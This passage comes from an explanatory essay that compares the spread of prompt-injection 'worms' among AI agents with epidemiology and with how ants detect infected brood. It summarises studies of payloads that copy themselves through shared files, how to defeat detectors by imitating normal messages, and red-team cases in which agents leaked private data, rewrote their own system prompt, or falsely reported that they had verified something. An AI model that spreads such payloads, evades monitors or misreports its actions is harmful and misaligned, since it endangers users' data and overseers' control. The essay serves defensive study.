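*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) measured R directly in simulations. Its agents were personal assistants, each with its own user and private memory. They could not message one another, but their users exchanged ordinary files, such as reports and handoff notes. An assistant that read a file containing a payload could save the payload's instructions in its memory and write them into the next file it produced. The payload also included an instruction to send each new file to the attacker's web service, which inserted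 a fresh copy of the full payload.

The researchers ran each of four models in three simulated communities of 30 people and their assistants. At the start, three assistants each held a file with the payload. Each run lasted just over 50 time steps.

| Model | Early R, steps 0–15 (agents counted) | Later R, steps 16–30 | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | 60–80% |
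| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 90–100% |

Early R was above 1 for every model. It later fell below 1 because few clean agents were left, not because any defence was working. The later figures are somewhat too low because the runs ended before some agents could pass on the payload.

These estimates are rough because each model had only 19 to 30 early cases. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest early R, but one of its 25 agents compromised 19 others. Without that agent, its R would be about 1.4, close to the rest. The researchers also had to infer who compromised whom from the order in which agents read files. The estimates still show that the payload could sustain itself without direct messages between agents, at least with the help of the attacker's web service.

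In a larger set of smaller simulations, the researchers measured separately how often assistants encountered a payload and how often they adopted it. An assistant that read a compromised file adopted the attacker's goal in 69 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But when a clean assistant read a file, the file was compromised only 18 to 55% of the time. How often clean assistants encountered the payload therefore limited its spread more than their resistance to it did.

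### Superspreading

Across all four models, early R averaged 1.7 new compromises per compromised agent, but transmission was uneven. In these runs, 53% of compromised agents compromised nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Epidemiologists call this pattern *superspreading*.

Some of the unevenness is luck. Even if every agent were equally likely to pass a payload on, the top 20% would cause about half of all transmissions at an R near 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's runs were close to this, with the top 20% causing 49% of transmissions and no agent compromising more than three others. In the other three models' runs, the top 20% caused 65 to 80%, which suggests that some of those agents were in a better position to spread the payload.

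The three largest spreaders compromised 19, 16 and 12 other agents, and each was the agent whose files the most others read in its run. Well-connected agents spread the payload further because so many others read what they wrote. Being well connected did not make an agent easier to compromise. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others eventually picked up the payload.

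With superspreading, a system can be well above the threshold and still have a long record of incidents that stopped by themselves. Suppose one agent in ten compromises 20 others and the rest compromise nobody. R is 2, as in the example with 20 contacts each, but about 92% of outbreaks that start from a random agent die out, compared with 18% when all agents spread equally.

It also means that defences at a few points can prevent much of the spread. If the operator of the imaginary system could protect the right tenth of its agents, R would fall to zero. Nobody knows in advance which agents will be superspreaders, but a file server can count each file's readers before an outbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends screening the most widely shared files first, but does not test how much this would reduce R.

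Isolating the agent that wrote such a file may not be enough. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly compromised 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Those agents and their successors made up 22 of the run's 30 cases. In another run, one line of transmission paused for 23 steps and then compromised five more agents. In R = k × p × T, T must therefore cover the time until the last copy of the payload is out of circulation, which can be long after its author stops working.

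### Hubs, broadcasts and chains

The formulas so far treat all agents as equally well connected. In a real topology, the damage an attack does can depend heavily on where it starts. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested this with groups of six agents. When the attacker was at the hub of a star, through which all messages passed, the attack succeeded in 65% of cases. It succeeded in 33% when all agents could talk to each other, and in 24% when the attacker was at one of the star's points. These three setups ranked in the same order across six model families.

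In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference among 10,000 simulated agents. Pairs of agents tried to agree on one of two words, and the researchers planted agents that always insisted on the word the population had rejected. On a network with strong hubs, the median share of planted agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had few connections.

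These agents changed a convention without injecting anything, and a single agent usually had no effect. The experiment also relied on response patterns from older models such as GPT-4o. For these reasons, its figures should not be read as thresholds for prompt injection. But it supports the same conclusion about hubs. It also raises doubts about formulas that assume any agent can meet any other, because for most of the models, agents on a network were easier to tip into a new convention than agents in a fully mixed population.

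A hub is less dangerous if it cannot write to all its neighbours at once. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) highlights a result from epidemic theory that the epidemic threshold depends on whether each member contacts all its neighbours or divides a fixed number of contacts among them. An agent with 50 neighbours makes 50 contacts per cycle under the first rule but perhaps five under the second. A limit on outgoing messages therefore reduces R most at the hubs, which could otherwise spread the compromise to the most agents.

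A broadcast channel makes every member a hub. On a forum where all agents read every post, k is the number of members minus one. Wang and Saxena combined this value of k with published injection tests in which the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed 10.7% of injections. At that rate, R passes 1 once a message has ten readers. With ten readers per message, one compromised agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, and with 20 the chance is 85%.

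These estimates are high for the attacks in those tests, because an agent that follows an injection does not always pass it on. In the private copy of Moltbook, for example, almost nothing spread beyond the first reader. A forum can have a very large k but a small R. If a single post is enough to push R above 1, though, isolating the author afterwards comes too late. The operator has to check posts before they appear, or remove them before most members have read them.

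In a chain, each agent writes only to the next one, so a compromised agent can compromise at most one other. R therefore equals p and cannot exceed 1, but the compromise can still travel far. Zhang and colleagues passed their payload along chains of up to five hops. When agents recommended an add-on that contained the payload, 96% of hops succeeded. At that rate, the payload would get through 17 hops in half of all chains. When agents had to reproduce the payload as text, 74% of hops succeeded, and half of all chains would end within three hops.

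Two weaker studies fit this pattern. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated an R of 0.86 for false claims when agents formed a ring and 1.21 when they formed a network with hubs. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) found that a preference for a certain style of reasoning faded along a chain but grew stronger when all agents evaluated each other. That experiment had only three agents, and neither study involved hijacking.

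*Share-Borne AI Virus* is an exception. Across its 36 smaller simulations, with all models pooled, measures of network structure such as the number of connections and clustering had almost no correlation with how far the payload spread. The file-sharing networks were all connected random graphs of 3 to 12 agents, so they may have varied too little for topology to matter.

### Where the models fail

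The formulas treat p as a constant, but payloads change as agents pass them on. In Zhang and colleagues' text chains, the wording weakened from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a version without the attacker's web service, in which the assistants had to copy the payload from memory. Assistants that carried the payload left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. An R measured at the first hop would overstate such an outbreak. A first-hop R can also understate an outbreak, since a few of the altered payloads in *Mind Viruses* spread better than the original.

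Attempts on the same model are not independent either. In the AgentWorm trials, the first attempt compromised GLM-5 in 48% of cases. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 56%, because an attack that failed once usually kept failing. Overlapping connections between agents cause a similar problem. If an agent's five contacts also talk to each other, some of its messages will reach agents that another contact has already compromised, and the outbreak will grow more slowly than R predicts.

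Agents that run the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of 15 published designs for trading agents used models from the GPT-4 family, so a payload tuned to that family would have much the same chance of success at nearly every hop. Averaging over a mixed population can hide this risk. Suppose half of the agents adopt a payload with probability 0.4, the other half never do, and each compromised agent makes five contacts before isolation. If all the agents mix evenly, the average probability is 0.2 and R = 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the susceptible agents talk only to each other, R among them is 5 × 0.4 = 2. Wu and colleagues at Tencent handle such cases by calculating a single R from a table of transmission rates between every pair of model types. They warn that R has to be estimated in the actual system, not from a test of one hop.

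Mixing models helps only if the attacker has not prepared for it. *Agent Smith* tested a population split evenly between two models, and an image designed to work on both compromised almost all the agents.

Shared weaknesses can also cause harm without anything spreading from agent to agent. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with 400 agents that all used one model's trading decisions. When the model tended to sell as prices fell, the agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3% without any attack. A compromised agent could exploit this by pushing a price down. The others would sell because the price fell, without being compromised themselves, so R would be zero and isolating the compromised agent would not undo the damage.

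The most serious problem is that attackers can raise p on purpose. In one of the tests that Wang and Saxena cite, GPT-5.4 followed 63.3% of injections when attackers adapted to the defences. At that rate, two readers per message are enough to push R above 1.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports what it cost to develop a payload that spreads between assistants. An AI agent, supervised by the researchers, repeatedly rewrote the payload until it reliably reached a second assistant. This took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in fees for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna, not counting the cost of the rewriting agent. The researchers stopped their search on the stronger Grok 4.6 after $59, when about 20% of runs reached a second assistant. Success rates on Luna had stayed near zero for a long stretch of the search, so a low p may only mean that nobody has searched for long enough.

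To be safe against a determined attacker, an owner should therefore assume p is close to 1. The deadline for isolating the agent then shrinks from 1/(k × p) to 1/k cycles. With five contacts per cycle, that is a fifth of a cycle, so the owner would have to stop the agent before it sent its second message.

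## Detecting a compromised agent from outside

A detector is most useful if it finds a compromised agent before that agent can compromise others. Some ants detect brood infected with a deadly fungus before the infection can spread to other ants. In *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*, Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018) studied this in the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, using the soil fungus *Metarhizium brunneum*.

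A spore of this fungus sticks to an insect and grows through its outer skin within a day or two. The fungus then multiplies inside the body, and during this incubation period it cannot infect other ants. After the insect dies, the fungus breaks out of the corpse and releases millions of new spores.

### How ants find infected pupae

The researchers put spores on pupae, young ants that are turning into adults inside a cocoon. Each pupa then spent up to ten days in a dish with two workers. The workers opened the cocoons of 8 of 25 pupae at the lowest dose, 18 of 25 at the middle dose and 21 of 25 at the highest. They opened none of the 24 cocoons treated with a spore-free liquid.

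Most of the opened pupae were still alive, and no fungus had grown out of them. To check whether the workers had chosen correctly, the researchers removed the pupae, sterilised their surfaces and waited. Fungus grew from 85% of the pupae that the workers had opened, and from 25% of the exposed pupae that they had left closed. So the workers missed some infections and may have opened some healthy pupae. But they rarely seem to mistake an unexposed pupa for an infected one. Workers opened none of 67 unexposed pupae, including those in two smaller tests with another population and a related species, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%.

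Ants communicate partly through waxy compounds on their skin called cuticular hydrocarbons, so Pull and colleagues tested the effect of removing them. They let infections develop in pupae for three days, then washed some in pentane, a solvent that strips off much of this coating. They washed others in water and left the rest unwashed. Over the next four hours, workers opened 72% fewer of the pentane-washed pupae. Washing in water made no clear difference, so handling alone did not explain the result.

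Pentane removes many compounds at once, so this test does not show which ones the workers detect. A chemical analysis of 24 hydrocarbons found four candidates, which were more abundant on opened pupae than on unexposed pupae or on exposed pupae that the workers had left closed. None of the four came from the fungus. When the researchers injected pupae with fungal cell-wall material but no live fungus, two of the four compounds increased within two days. The cue therefore seems to come at least partly from the pupa's immune response, and it probably builds up until the workers react. Later experiments tested whether pupae also actively signal their infection.

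After opening a cocoon, the workers bite holes in the pupa and spray it with poison, mostly formic acid. This kills the pupa and usually the fungus. Of the exposed pupae kept without ants, 88% released spores. Groups of eight workers reduced that share by 65% within a day of opening the cocoon, and by 95% within five days. Groups of three were slower, and 70% of their pupae still released spores if the researchers separated them from the ants after one day.

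The last experiment measured the effect on other ants. Groups of five ants received either a pupa covered in fresh spores or an infected pupa that the researchers had disinfected with scissors and synthetic poison. In the groups with the spore-covered pupa, 42% of the ants died of the fungus, while none did in the other groups. Because the researchers did the disinfecting, this shows the benefit of successful disinfection but not how often ants achieve it.

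The ants that received a spore-covered pupa cleaned off all the spores, but too late to prevent infection. In the formula R = k × p × T, T is counted only from when the host becomes contagious. If workers destroy the infection before then, T and R are both zero, however many contacts the pupa has.

### Whether agents have an incubation period

A compromised agent usually has no such delay, because it can send the payload in its next message. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. In one test, an agent received a single message with instructions to hand over private data and pass the request on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit a limit on how many actions they could take.

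Some compromises lie dormant. For example, Coral's text could stay inactive in Quake's start-up file until the next restart. Scanning such files before each restart could find the payload, although Quake could also have passed the text on immediately.

Designers can also create a delay by holding every message until a detector has checked it. This slows the agents' work, and the detector has only one message or one round of messages to judge, whereas the ants have days to detect an infection and their cue gets stronger over that time. A language model also has no immune system that changes its surface when it starts following the wrong instructions, so a detector has to look for the effects of a compromise in what the agent writes, whom it influences and what it does.

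### Reading the messages

The simplest detector is another language model that reads the agents' messages. Huang and colleagues proposed two versions in 2024. In one, an additional agent called an inspector reviews the messages. In the other, the agents challenge what their peers tell them.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, tested peer challenge and an inspector on groups in which some agents pushed wrong answers to common-sense questions. On GPT-4o-mini, 59% of agents gave wrong answers after three rounds with no defence, compared with 46% when peers challenged each other and 27% with an inspector. On Qwen3-235B, the figures were 79%, 73% and 76%, so neither method helped much. The inspector did better on Qwen when the attack tried to make agents misuse tools, reducing the share of misbehaving agents from 14% to 5%.

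These figures measure the damage after three rounds, not how often the inspector recognised a compromised agent or wrongly accused a healthy one. Mistaken criticism may have done some harm. On mathematics questions with Qwen, the share of agents answering incorrectly rose from 11% to 16% under both methods.

Inspection may work better when the inspector has a definite rule to check against. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment had such a rule and rejected almost every cheat. Deciding whether a colleague's argument is honest is harder.

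Smaller text classifiers need less computing power but can be very unreliable. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested two on 284 attack texts and 177 harmless ones in English, Kurdish and Arabic. A classifier from ProtectAI caught 45% of the English attacks and flagged 2% of the harmless English texts. In Kurdish it flagged nearly everything, including 97.5% of the harmless texts. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 raised no false alarms but caught only about 1% of attacks in each language.

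### When attackers control the check

Peer review depends on the peers being independent. Microsoft Research showed how it can fail when one attacker controls several of them. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only ordinary registration. Each agent contacted the same victim about an invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it, so even a careful victim that asked for confirmation would be asking the attacker.

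Many agents complied. One heard from all three accounts within eight seconds, then named five agents it had exchanged private messages with and summarized those conversations. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, although the logs showed it had not. Some agents refused, including one that wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", but Microsoft Research does not report what share refused.

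The attackers could also make other agents suspect a healthy one. They persuaded one agent to post a false warning about another and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. A system that isolates whichever agent its peers accuse would give attackers a way to remove healthy agents.

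In another test, the attacker was hard to trace because an innocent agent asked the questions. The attacker told this agent to act as a helper for a newcomer and to report back on the newcomer's set-up. The helper wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the newcomer revealed its user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. None of the helper's messages mentioned the attacker or repeated the attacker's wording. The questions looked ordinary to the newcomer, and the task looked routine to the helper. Only someone who could follow the whole chain of messages would have seen where the information went.

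Strong results for individual models may not carry over to such networks. Microsoft notes in a later post that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injections in an earlier simulated marketplace, while even GPT-5 struggled in the network. The models and attacks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Microsoft Research recommends that platforms record which agent said what to whom, and check whether agents that confirm a claim are independent. Such records would also let a detector see more of the agents' communication than any single agent can.

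### Looking for outliers in the communication graph

Graph-based detectors treat the population as a network in which each agent is a node and each channel between two agents is an edge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced an influential version. It runs after every round of conversation, in four steps:

1. A small text-embedding model turns each agent's latest and earlier replies into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This vector is the node's starting feature.
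2. The same model turns the messages between each pair of agents into vectors, which become the features of the edges.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector by combining it with the vectors of the agents that write to it and with the messages they sent. After several such updates, the vector also reflects more distant agents.
4. A final formula turns the vector into a score f and then into a probability that the agent is compromised, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%.

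The researchers train the network on recorded conversations in which they have labelled the attackers. When the network flags an agent, the system cuts that agent's outgoing links.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector against agents told to spread wrong answers, attacks through tools, and false entries in an agent's memory. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the share of agents giving wrong answers rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds without the detector, but ended at 28% with it. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups, reducing the final share of misbehaving agents from 23% to 2% in a group of 80.

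The detector did not help in every test. In tool attacks on groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four topologies tested. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some other agents have already been compromised by the time the system identifies an attacker.

### Detection without examples of attacks

G-Safeguard needs labelled attacks to learn from, but an owner will rarely have examples of the next attack. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains only on normal conversations to avoid this problem. It describes each agent with three concatenated vectors: one for the agent's own reply, one averaging its neighbours' replies, and one averaging the whole group's. A small neural network compresses them into a single vector, z.

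To give the network something to learn from, the researchers take normal replies and add random noise to their vectors. Training pulls the z vectors of normal agents together and pushes those of the altered agents away. When the detector runs, agent i receives the score

s(i) = −(1/N) × [sim(zᵢ, z₁) + sim(zᵢ, z₂) + … + sim(zᵢ, z_N)]

Here N is the number of agents and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The higher the score, the less the agent resembles the rest of the group.

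Suppose four of five agents are healthy and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the fifth. Each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself. A healthy agent scores −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = −0.76, and the fifth scores −(1 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = −0.28. The fifth has the highest score, so the detector flags it.

Now suppose three of the five agents are compromised and resemble each other as closely as healthy ones do. Each compromised agent scores −0.60 and each healthy agent scores −0.44, so the detector would flag the healthy agents. A method that looks for outliers can therefore help only while the compromised agents are a minority, or at least do not resemble each other.

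Miao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o-mini agents, BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60% to 94%, depending on the attack and topology. G-Safeguard reached 94–100% on the kinds of attack it was trained on. When the researchers trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memories, its AUC fell to 60–64%, while BlindGuard reached 73–79%.

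In all these tests, exactly three agents were compromised and BlindGuard always flagged three. For each compromised agent it missed, it therefore flagged an uncompromised one, and it would have flagged three agents even if none were compromised. The tests don't measure the false-positive rate in normal operation, where the detector has to determine whether any agent is compromised.

### The 2026 successors

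G-Safeguard and BlindGuard were built to find the original attackers, but agents that an attacker has persuaded, or converts, can keep spreading the compromise after the system cuts the attacker off. *INFA-GUARD* estimates one probability that an agent is an attacker and another that it is a convert. Its features include the change in an agent's replies since the previous round, because a convert starts out normal and then shifts.

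The detector also uses the topology of the agent graph. If compromise spreads only between neighbours, an agent suspected of having caught it must have at least one compromised neighbour. When all its neighbours appear healthy, either the suspicion is a false positive or the detector has missed a compromised neighbour. This reasoning fails if the payload arrives by a route the graph does not include, such as a poisoned web page or a shared file.

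Zhou and colleagues compared their system with the others on five sets of attacks. The table shows the average share of agents that misbehaved or gave wrong answers after three rounds, calculated from their results.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% |
| Peers challenge each other | 32% | 42% |
| Inspector | 22% | 36% |
| G-Safeguard | 17% | 15% |
| INFA-GUARD | 11% | 10% |

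The graph detectors clearly did better, but they were trained on labelled examples of attacks. INFA-GUARD also treats its two groups differently after detection, so its lead over G-Safeguard does not come from better detection alone.

*PropGuard* (2026) tracks how malicious influence spreads as agents collaborate. According to *SAIGuard* (2026), a detector called XG-Guard can identify the words that made an agent look suspicious, which could help a person decide whether an alarm is justified.

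*CatchBench* (2026) finds that the detector evaluations it reviews concentrate on attacks rather than harmless faults, such as an agent working from outdated data. A high detection rate in attack experiments therefore gives little indication of how often a detector would flag healthy agents that behave strangely.

### Attackers who imitate normal messages

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) explains why strong results against obvious attacks can be misleading. Suppose a detector gives every normal message a score of at least γ, accepts any message that scores 0 or more, and changes its score by at most L for each unit of distance between messages' embedding vectors. Any message within a distance of γ/L of a normal one must pass. If γ = 2 and L = 4, for example, an attacker can move at least 0.5 away from a normal message without being detected.

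Training on obvious attacks can widen this gap. When normal and malicious messages are far apart, the detector can separate them without drawing a tight boundary around the normal ones. It may end up with a large γ, which looks like confidence but leaves an attacker more room.

The researchers tested attackers that kept their messages close to normal ones, or stirred up disagreement so that normal messages became more varied. They used three models on three kinds of task. G-Safeguard improved the group's accuracy by more than one percentage point in only four of the nine combinations. GUARDIAN, a similar detector, did so in one and reduced accuracy in seven. The researchers did not test BlindGuard, which also relies on compromised agents having unusual vectors.

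An attacker who stays inconspicuous also does less damage to an undefended group. In the most detailed test, which used exam questions and a small Llama model, an obvious attack cut the undefended group's accuracy from 65% to 21%, while subtler attacks cut it only to between 37% and 40%. With G-Safeguard on, accuracy was 42% under the obvious attack and 30% under the most effective subtle one. The detector therefore forced the attacker to use a weaker attack, but that attack did more damage with the detector on than off.

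Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose using the model's own uncertainty as well. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and their method withholds or discounts messages in which the probability is at some points spread over many words. Under the subtle attacks, this raised average accuracy on the exam questions from 39% to 53%. But the attackers designed their messages to look normal to an embedding model, not to appear confident, so the method has not been tested against an attacker who targets it.

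Evidence also disappears as agents repeat what they have heard. On the subtle attacks, the uncertainty measure's score fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 by the third, where 0.5 means no useful signal. The embedding measure's score fell from 0.60 to 0.50. Withholding suspicious messages from the start slowed this decline. The signal fell below the researchers' threshold in the first round when every agent could talk to every other, and in the third when they were connected in a chain. Waiting a little gives workers a clearer cue about infected pupae, but among agents that talk to each other it can leave a detector unable to distinguish the source from those it has influenced.

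### Watching what an agent does

A different kind of detector ignores the messages and checks the agent's actions. AgentShield inspects every tool call before it runs, using three kinds of tripwire:

- **Fake tools.** The agent's list of tools includes three that no legitimate task needs, with names such as "exfiltrate data to attacker server". Calling one does nothing except raise an alarm.
- **Planted credentials.** The system contains five fake secrets, including a password and an access key. An alarm goes off if one appears in an outgoing call.
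- **Allowlists.** Payments may go only to known accounts, emails only to approved domains, and web requests only to approved addresses.

Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four models in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26 to 37% of them, but in most of the others the model had ignored the injection. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed and all 125 that GPT-5-mini followed. Other results in the same paper give much lower success rates for the attacks, including zero for GPT-5-mini, which makes these detection rates less certain.

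There were no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini, but these were 97 tasks repeated five times, which is weaker evidence than 485 different tasks. The result also depends on the allowlist. A company that pays a new supplier every week would get an alarm each time unless someone updated the list first.

Allowlists raised the most alarms, with 120 on GPT-4o-mini compared with 15 from the fake tools. The planted credentials detected nothing in the standard tests, because the agents had no reason to browse the files that contained them. However, the planted credentials did detect attacks designed to steal credentials.

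The researchers then wrote 48 attacks that assumed the attacker knew about the defence, in some cases in full detail. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 43 runs, and AgentShield caught all of them. GPT-5-mini followed none of the attacks. AgentShield missed 5 of 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. These seven escaped because the allowlist either failed to catch account numbers written with extra spaces or did not check one of the fields where an agent could put stolen data. Warning agents that a fake tool was a trap did not reliably stop them from using it.

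These attacks were handwritten and targeted single agents, and Rassul and Rashid point out that an attacker can still get through by using an approved tool to contact an approved recipient. In a population, many attacks pass from one agent to the next this way. The mail agent in the invoice example is supposed to write to the payment agent, so its message would trigger none of the three tripwires. One would trigger only when the payment agent tried to pay an unknown account. That could prevent the theft, but it would not stop a payload from spreading through ordinary messages beforehand.

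Planted credentials could be more useful in a population than they were in these tests. If every agent had its own fake password, a password that turned up elsewhere would show which agent's files had leaked, though not who had asked for them.

### Shared blind spots

An inspector that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same payloads that fool them. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking largely by style, so text that an agent mistakes for its user's request may also look legitimate to the inspector. The payload can also contain instructions aimed at the inspector, which has to read the payload to check it.

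Suppose one payload in ten fools an agent and one in ten gets past the inspector. If the agent and inspector have unrelated weaknesses, one payload in a hundred does both. If they have the same weaknesses, one in ten does both, because the inspector misses every payload that fools the agent.

Running the inspector on a different model from the agents it checks should reduce the overlap in their blind spots, unless the attacker has prepared for both models, as in *Agent Smith*. A graph detector doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, but it has blind spots too. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard both use similar small text-embedding models, so a message that gets past one may well get past the other.

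Fixed rules are harder to defeat by persuasion. An allowlist permits the same things however persuasive a message is, so the attacker has to find a gap in the list. Rassul and Rashid argue for adding this kind of detection to defences that try to block injections. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew the defence got past all 12 systems tested.

A detector can also use the same model without relying on its judgement. A system called MELON runs the agent a second time with key data hidden and compares its actions across the two runs. If the agent still takes the same suspicious action without the user's request, the instruction probably came from somewhere else. This can work even when the model has been completely fooled. According to Rassul and Rashid, MELON catches most attacks, but it doubles the computation and raises a false alarm in about 9% of cases.

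## When an infected insect reports itself

All the detectors described so far work from outside, using traces that a compromise happens to leave. Some infected ants make detection easier by producing a smell that leads their nestmates to kill them.

### Telling a signal from a cue

A cue and a signal can carry the same information, but they exist for different reasons. Mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide in human breath, which is a cue because people do not breathe out to inform mosquitoes. The bright colours of a poison frog are a signal because they evolved through their effect on predators. Over many generations, selection tends to make a signal clearer, but it can make a cue fainter if detection harms the animal producing it.

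The receiver's reaction does not show whether the smell of an infected insect evolved as a signal or is a by-product of illness. Pull and colleagues traced the smell of infected pupae at least partly to the immune response, so it could have been just a by-product.

In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) kept some infected pupae with workers and others alone to test whether the pupae signal their illness or only give off a by-product of it. A by-product should appear in every infected pupa, whereas a signal that takes resources to produce should appear only when workers are there to respond.

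### Infected pupae with and without an audience

The researchers used the same ant and fungus as Pull and colleagues. They treated each worker pupa, which would normally grow into a sterile worker, with about 95 spores in liquid or with the same liquid without spores. After three days alone, each pupa spent up to 42 more hours alone or with two adult workers. The final analysis covered 323 worker pupae: 69 infected and alone, 133 infected with workers, 64 healthy and alone, and 57 healthy with workers.

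Adult workers rub their own surface compounds onto the brood, so the researchers had to separate these from the compounds the pupae made. For three weeks beforehand, they fed the adults sugar rich in carbon-13, a harmless form of carbon slightly heavier than the usual one. The workers' compounds then contained extra heavy carbon, while the pupae's own compounds kept the natural share, which is 4.4% in the molecular fragments measured. If heavy carbon makes up 20% of a compound on the workers and 8.3% of it on a pupa, the workers contributed (8.3 − 4.4)/(20 − 4.4) = 25% of that compound on the pupa, and the pupa made the other 75%.

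Two hydrocarbons with 33 carbon atoms rose only in infected pupae that had workers with them. The test for this combined effect of infection and workers gave p = 0.008 for one compound and p = 0.036 for the other, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Together, the two compounds distinguished this group from infected pupae alone (p = 0.0001), healthy pupae with workers (p = 0.012) and healthy pupae alone (p = 0.002).

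The immune response does not explain the pattern. In a separate run with 117 worker pupae, infection raised the activity of three immune genes, but the presence of workers made no clear difference to that activity. If the compounds only accompanied the immune response, infected pupae should also have produced them when alone.

The isotope method corrects for compounds that workers add, but not for other effects of licking and handling. Workers may lick or handle infected pupae more than healthy ones, which could change a pupa's coating even if the pupa does not respond to the workers' presence. Dawson and colleagues excluded pupae that looked damaged or dead, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

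### Moving the smell to healthy pupae

To test whether the smell alone is enough, the researchers made an extract by washing the surface compounds off infected pupae that workers had just unpacked from their cocoons. They made a second extract from sham-treated pupae that workers had left in their cocoons. They then coated each healthy pupa with one of the extracts, using the amount from about three pupae, and added two workers.

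Workers unpacked a larger share of the 76 healthy worker pupae with the signal extract than of the 64 with the other extract (p = 0.0496). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an increase. This is defensible because the researchers had predicted an increase, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The signal extract had a clearer effect on healthy queen pupae. Within four hours, workers unpacked five of the 35 with the signal extract (14.3%) and one of the 38 with the other (2.6%; one-sided p = 0.0145).

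Workers unpacked none of 21 pupae treated with the solvent alone, so the procedure did not trigger the unpacking. They also unpacked none of 41 pupae treated with a synthetic compound that makes honeybees remove their brood. That compound is a minor part of the ants' mixture, and the researchers do not yet know which part the workers respond to.

In *Ants Signal Deadly Infection* (2025), the researchers' institute, ISTA, calls these results conclusive, which is too strong for the worker pupae. In addition, the control extract came from healthy pupae, not from infected pupae with no workers present. The experiment supports the claim that the smell of an infected, unpacked pupa triggers unpacking, but it does not isolate the part of the smell that pupae add when workers are present. The case for a signal therefore still depends mainly on the first experiment.

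### Why queen pupae stay silent

Dawson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 103 queen pupae. These are much larger, so the researchers gave them about ten times as many spores.

| | Worker pupae | Queen pupae |
|---|---|---|
| Surface compounds when infected and with workers | Two rise (p = 0.008 and 0.036) | No clear change (all p > 0.14) |
| Unpacking of infected compared with healthy pupae | More frequent (p = 0.0037) | No clear difference (p = 0.115) |
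| Amount of fungus, middle to late period | Rises (p = 0.0007) | Falls almost threefold (p = 0.006) |

The fungus measurements suggest that silent queen pupae aren't cheating by protecting their own future at the colony's expense. The fungus kept multiplying in worker pupae, but in queen pupae it peaked and then fell back to about its early level. Healthy queen pupae also had 35% higher immune activity than healthy worker pupae, which may have given them an advantage from the start.

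Dawson and colleagues conclude that pupae signal only when they are failing to control an infection. Both kinds of pupa activated their immune genes, but only the kind that could not control the infection produced the signal. A colony that killed every infected pupa would lose some that could have recovered, including queens, which take a lot of resources to raise.

This conclusion depends on comparing two castes that differ in many other ways. Among infected worker pupae, those with more fungus did not produce more of the signal compounds, although the amount of fungus may be a poor measure of a pupa's chances of survival. The most informative test would be to give queen pupae an infection they cannot control. Dawson and colleagues expect the queen pupae to signal in that case, but have not yet run the test.

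### Hamilton's rule for a worker and a future queen

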